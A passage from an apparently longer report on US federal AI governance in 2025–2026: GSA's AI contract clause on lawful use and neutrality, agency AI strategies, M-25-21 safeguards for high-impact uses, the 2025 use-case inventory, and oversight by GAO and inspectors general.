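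The rulings are easier to reconcile than their language suggests. Lin accepted that the department may choose its suppliers, and the appeals court dealt only with the department's systems and the contractors who work on them. Neither ruling supports a presidential order that every civilian agency drop a company because of a quarrel with the military.

The Pentagon may remove Anthropic's Claude and bar it from defence work, but civilian agencies can buy it under the new OneGov agreement. Wilkinson said the company's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appeared solid. HHS, which dropped Claude in March, has since given Anthropic a contract without competition.

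### GSA's contract terms on lawful use and neutrality

On March 6, a week after it removed Anthropic, GSA published a draft contract clause that would have settled the same dispute for every AI company on the schedule. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

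Under the draft, for example, a vendor whose policy forbade compiling profiles of protesters could not have used that policy to refuse an agency that had a lawful reason to compile them. But the draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and it did not specify what should happen when a model had learned in training to refuse.

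The same draft put the administration's neutrality rules into contract language, drawing on Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), and OMB's follow-up memo, M-26-04. Vendors would have had to make commercial efforts to keep their systems truthful, nonpartisan, and free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". A vendor that lost a contract for failing to do so would have had to pay the agency's reasonable costs of removing the system. Other terms would have banned foreign AI and the training of any model on government data.

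Industry objected to the draft's scope as much as to its politics. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and would have been responsible for the conduct of a large AI developer whose standard terms it could not negotiate. GSA published a narrower version on June 17, backing away from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and capping vendors' liability for removal costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

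That version drew more than 75 comments. Nvidia argued that publishers of open models, which anyone can download and run, could not meet duties owed to a government they had no relationship with. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for those models and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Both had a point about how little control such companies have. But if neither the developer nor the reseller is responsible for meeting these duties, an agency can't hold anyone to them.

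GSA issued the final clause at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, set out the main changes:

- The clause covers AI that the government buys, and generally leaves out AI that a contractor uses only internally.
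- Subcontractors take on its duties only if they handle government data.
- Liability for removal costs stops at 25% of the order.
- Vendors must report within seven days any material change that makes a model markedly more biased, less safe or less truthful.

Each of the three checks above covers only the version of the model tested, a weakness the reporting duty helps address.

On lawful use, the final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The government may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. A company that wants to keep limits like Anthropic's should negotiate them into the contract rather than rely on its standard usage policy.

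GSA removed most of the neutrality language. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to have their models put accuracy and objectivity first and admit uncertainty. But they must still supply documents on the "unbiased AI principles" on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had criticised the OneGov deals, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration could still use the wording to pressure a vendor, though with less room than the March draft gave it.

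## Publishing strategies and putting safeguards on high-impact AI

OneGov and USAi gave agencies cheap access to AI tools. M-25-21 required agencies to publish their plans for using AI and, by April 3, 2026, to put safeguards on the uses that could do the most harm.

### Strategies and compliance plans

CFO Act agencies had to write their AI strategies using an OMB template and post them online by September 30, 2025. Each strategy had to cover the agency's main AI uses, AI maturity, research, and risk management. Vought wanted the public to be able to understand the strategies.

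Many agencies missed the September 30 deadline. That autumn, FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* counted roughly 20 compliance plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies, and found neither document for nine CFO Act agencies. When asked, NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown, but it didn't begin until October 1.

More strategies followed. A list kept by the reseller Carahsoft dates the HHS strategy to December 4, 2025, and the Veterans Affairs (VA) and Defense strategies to January 2026. The list, which may be incomplete, has only a December 2020 strategy for the Justice Department, only general AI guidance for the Department of Education, and only an inventory for the Small Business Administration.

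The strategies differ in how much they commit an agency to. GSA's *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Whitman, 2025) sorts uses into three tiers: a chatbot for every employee, models connected to a programme's own software, and AI features inside existing tools. The U.S. Department of Transportation listed its uses in its *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* and rated its own readiness in its *AI Maturity Assessment and Roadmap*. For the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the table below uses FedScoop's account of the department's compliance plan and the inventory figures in Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

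| Agency | Main uses | Barriers | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA | Staff chatbot, drafting purchasing documents, face matching for Login.gov | Data quality, IT infrastructure | AI tools for every employee, more training, more shared services; no dates |
| DHS | Law enforcement (86 of 238 uses) | IT infrastructure, data governance | Common IT tools, continuous security authorisation |
| Transportation | Spotting aviation risks, transcribing pilots' radio calls, planning snow clearance | Scattered computing, little AI-ready data, slow security reviews | "Execute", the third of four maturity levels, in all ten areas within two years |

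Transportation's target is the easiest to check because it has a date and a scale. At the "Execute" level, a department enforces its policies, runs its platforms and monitors their value. Transportation rated its AI strategy one level lower, at "Develop". But the department grades itself, and its early results are hard to interpret. In Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026), a senior official, Steven Bradbury, said AI had helped cut software production from 18 months to 18 weeks. That would be a large gain if it holds across projects. He also said 80% of staff "are now looking at the uses of AI", which measures interest more than use.

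In GSA's strategy, Whitman wrote that covered systems must offer human alternatives or fallback options, and that GSA must publish plain-language notices of AI use. M-25-21 had dropped the general duties of notice and opt-out, so GSA chose to keep a protection that other agencies could drop.

The barriers had changed little since 2024. The Department of Energy repeated its earlier complaints almost word for word, including that staff could not use the latest tools while services awaited FedRAMP authorisation.

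### When a chatbot becomes high-impact

M-25-21 regulates uses of AI, so the same product can need no safeguards in one office and all seven in another. If an employee asks an agency chatbot to summarise a policy memo, nobody's rights or benefits depend on the answer. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists summarising long reports among 20 common uses that an agency may report collectively.

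Suppose the benefits office starts using the chatbot on disability claims. If it only puts the documents in order and an officer reads the whole file, its output is probably not a principal basis for the decision. If the officer decides from the chatbot's summary alone, the summary probably is a principal basis, even though the request is nearly the same as the one about the memo. If the chatbot sorts claims into "likely eligible" and "likely ineligible" and officers reject claims on that basis, the use is clearly high-impact, even if an officer signs each rejection.

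The office must put the seven minimum practices in place before it relies on the chatbot to screen claims. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to this example.

| Minimum practice | What it means for the claims chatbot |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run it on past claims, compare its answers with sound decisions, and plan for the errors. If the vendor keeps the model secret, test it by querying it. |
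| Impact assessment | Record its purpose, costs, data, and effects on privacy and civil rights, and compare it with the current process. Add an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. |
| Ongoing monitoring | Look for new errors, especially after the vendor changes the model or the mix of claims changes. |
| Training | Teach claims officers to interpret its output, and repeat the training periodically. |
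| Human oversight | Make someone accountable and, where practicable, add a fail-safe, such as sending unclear claims to an officer. |
| Appeals | Give claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. The existing appeals process may be enough. |
| Feedback | Let officers and the public comment on the tool, where appropriate, and use what they report. |

The appeals practice is weaker because M-25-21 has no general requirement that agencies tell people when AI contributed to a decision. A claimant could therefore appeal without knowing that a chatbot had misread the file.

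Langevin described a similar case. Medicare was planning a model called WISeR to test AI in prior authorisation, the approval some treatments need before Medicare pays. If the AI wrongly flagged a treatment as suspicious, the patient could face a delay or a refusal.

An agency can avoid some or all of these duties in several ways, such as by rebutting in writing the presumption that AI used to decide benefit claims is high-impact.

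The office could also run the chatbot as a certified pilot, for example on 200 claims over two months. It would then have to apply the seven practices only where practicable. OMB's inventory questions about risk cover only fully deployed uses, so the public would learn less about a pilot. The memo requires pilots to be limited in duration but sets no maximum, so agencies can differ on how long a pilot may last.

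The Chief AI Officer can also waive a required practice after finding that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. After a hurricane, for instance, an officer might waive the independent review so emergency payments can start. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must renew the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies had to publish summaries of their waivers by April 3, 2026. Even when a use is too sensitive to list, they must include it in a public count of uses with waivers.

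### What agencies had done by April 3, 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. VA, which had the most to do, said it had complied. It answered the risk questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. It listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

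Some agencies' inventories did not support such confidence. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. These gaps matter because an agency must stop using high-impact AI that lacks a required practice unless its Chief AI Officer has waived that practice.

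The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) had not posted updated inventories and did not respond to FedScoop. The missing DHS inventory matters most because the department uses Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them biometrically. A partial shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse because "people knew this deadline was coming up".

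Transportation's case shows that the public can learn little about an agency's compliance from a good plan alone. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes a central system for recording risk decisions and waivers, and a committee of safety, privacy and civil rights experts that approves each use before deployment. Both may have worked well, but the public could not tell without an updated inventory.

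Other agencies reclassified some uses as not high-impact. Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and EPA did it for an AI records management system. These changes may be justified. An assistant that drafts emails is not a principal basis for a serious decision, so Energy's new label is probably right if staff use Copilot for ordinary office work. But changing the label removes all seven duties. Energy did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

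Waivers were rare. In autumn 2025, most compliance plans described a process for granting them, but no agency reported granting one. By the following April, FedScoop had found one waiver at Energy's Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. Energy had classified the tool as not high-impact, so M-25-21 did not require a waiver.

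Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said waivers could indicate "how risk management implementation is really going". But a low number of waivers could mean either that agencies are meeting the requirements or that they find it easier to relabel a use or call it a pilot.

### What the 2025 inventory counts

OMB published the combined 2025 inventory on April 14, 2026. It contained 3,611 AI uses, and agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. VA had 215 of those, almost half.

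News reports give different growth rates for the total because they use different 2024 figures. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) started from 1,757 uses and reported growth of 105%. Smith (2026), in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, gave a 2024 total of 2,133, which makes the increase 69%, although Smith wrote that the total had more than doubled. The 1,757 figure is probably OMB's first count, made before some agencies had reported. If so, 69% is the better estimate of growth.

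The 69% increase in reported AI uses overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, but FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the agency attributed this mainly to more complete reporting of research projects. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%. About 9% of the 3,611 reported uses had already ended, and only 1,818 were deployed or in a pilot.

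The inventory leaves out the defence, intelligence, national security and research uses that M-25-21 exempts, as well as uses an agency may lawfully withhold from the public. It also omits AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

Common office uses appear only in a collective list. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of CFO Act agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. A tool with that many users can take up less space in the inventory than a small research project, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much agencies use AI.

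Information on risk is also limited. Brookings, which counted safeguards still "in process" as missing, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required details. Agencies' submissions were due in December 2025, so this finding may not include answers they added around the April deadline. Even a complete entry gives little detail, because seven of OMB's nine risk questions are multiple choice. For example, an entry can show that an agency tested its claims chatbot, but not how many valid claims the chatbot got wrong.

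### Who checks the agencies

Most of the checking happens inside the agency that wants to use the AI. The Chief AI Officer must both promote adoption and oversee compliance. The independent reviewer of an impact assessment must not have helped develop the system, but works for the same agency. As GSA's Chief AI Officer, Whitman was responsible for AI adoption and also chaired the team that reviews requests to use AI. Transportation separates the two jobs more clearly by leaving approval to its expert committee, although that committee also answers to the department's leaders.

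OMB can ask agencies for their risk records and their decisions that an AI use is not high-impact, but it also leads the push for agencies to adopt AI.

There is a good case for leaving these decisions to agencies. A tool that reads medical scans fails in different ways from one that screens job applicants, and the people who run a programme know its risks best. M-25-21 therefore directs agencies to let trained officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level". Central approval of every use would probably also slow agencies down. Technologists told Brookings that a cautious culture already held projects back and that supervisors who allowed experiments helped.

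Langevin accepted that risks differ between agencies but argued that this does not justify different procedures for judging them. The inventory contains good evidence for this. Within DHS, Immigration and Customs Enforcement labelled uses not high-impact when their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact even though it noted that the output was not the sole basis. At the Justice Department, one office listed PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, and another listed what appears to be the same tool as not high-impact, a discrepancy that different missions can hardly explain.

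Agencies judged that 110 uses of AI presumed to be high-impact were not, often citing the principal-basis test. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. But that test would also cover minor tools, such as a chatbot that only puts claim documents in order.

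There is little sign that agencies used the new rules to relabel risky AI on a large scale. Of the uses previously flagged as risky that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, agencies labelled 175 high-impact and stopped flagging 32. Nine of those 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including some that help FBI field offices triage threats. The matching is incomplete because agencies rename projects and OMB lets them remove identification numbers from their public inventories. Requiring permanent public numbers would be an easy way to make relabelling visible.

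Outside scrutiny comes mainly from GAO, which audits agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requested by Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies interviewed said existing federal policy, such as privacy rules, could be an obstacle to using generative AI.

In March 2026, GAO (2026) examined privacy more closely and found that OMB's guidance gave direction on two of ten challenges experts had identified but did not fully address the other eight, according to HSToday's *GAO*. GAO recommended that OMB tell agencies which known privacy risks their policies should cover. Clearer guidance might also help with the obstacle officials had described, since staff who don't know what the rules allow are likely to hesitate.

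A month later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reported that some officials had trouble finding technical experts to evaluate vendors' proposals, and some found AI costs hard to understand. The agencies GAO spoke to did not regularly collect and share what they had learned from buying AI, so one agency could easily repeat another's mistake.

GAO also found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently disclosed its AI uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. The agency's inventory listed no high-impact uses, but this finding makes it harder to rely on. VA's inventory is fuller, but GAO has told Congress that the department has long had trouble managing IT projects. VA health care has been on GAO's list of high-risk government programmes since 2015.

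Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can examine individual systems more closely. Before OMB issued M-25-21, the DHS inspector general found that the department relied on AI vendors' self-assessments and did little validation of its own, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The inspector general recommended that DHS finish its framework for managing AI risk and set up a formal process to track and validate its uses of AI. DHS had finished the framework by autumn 2025.
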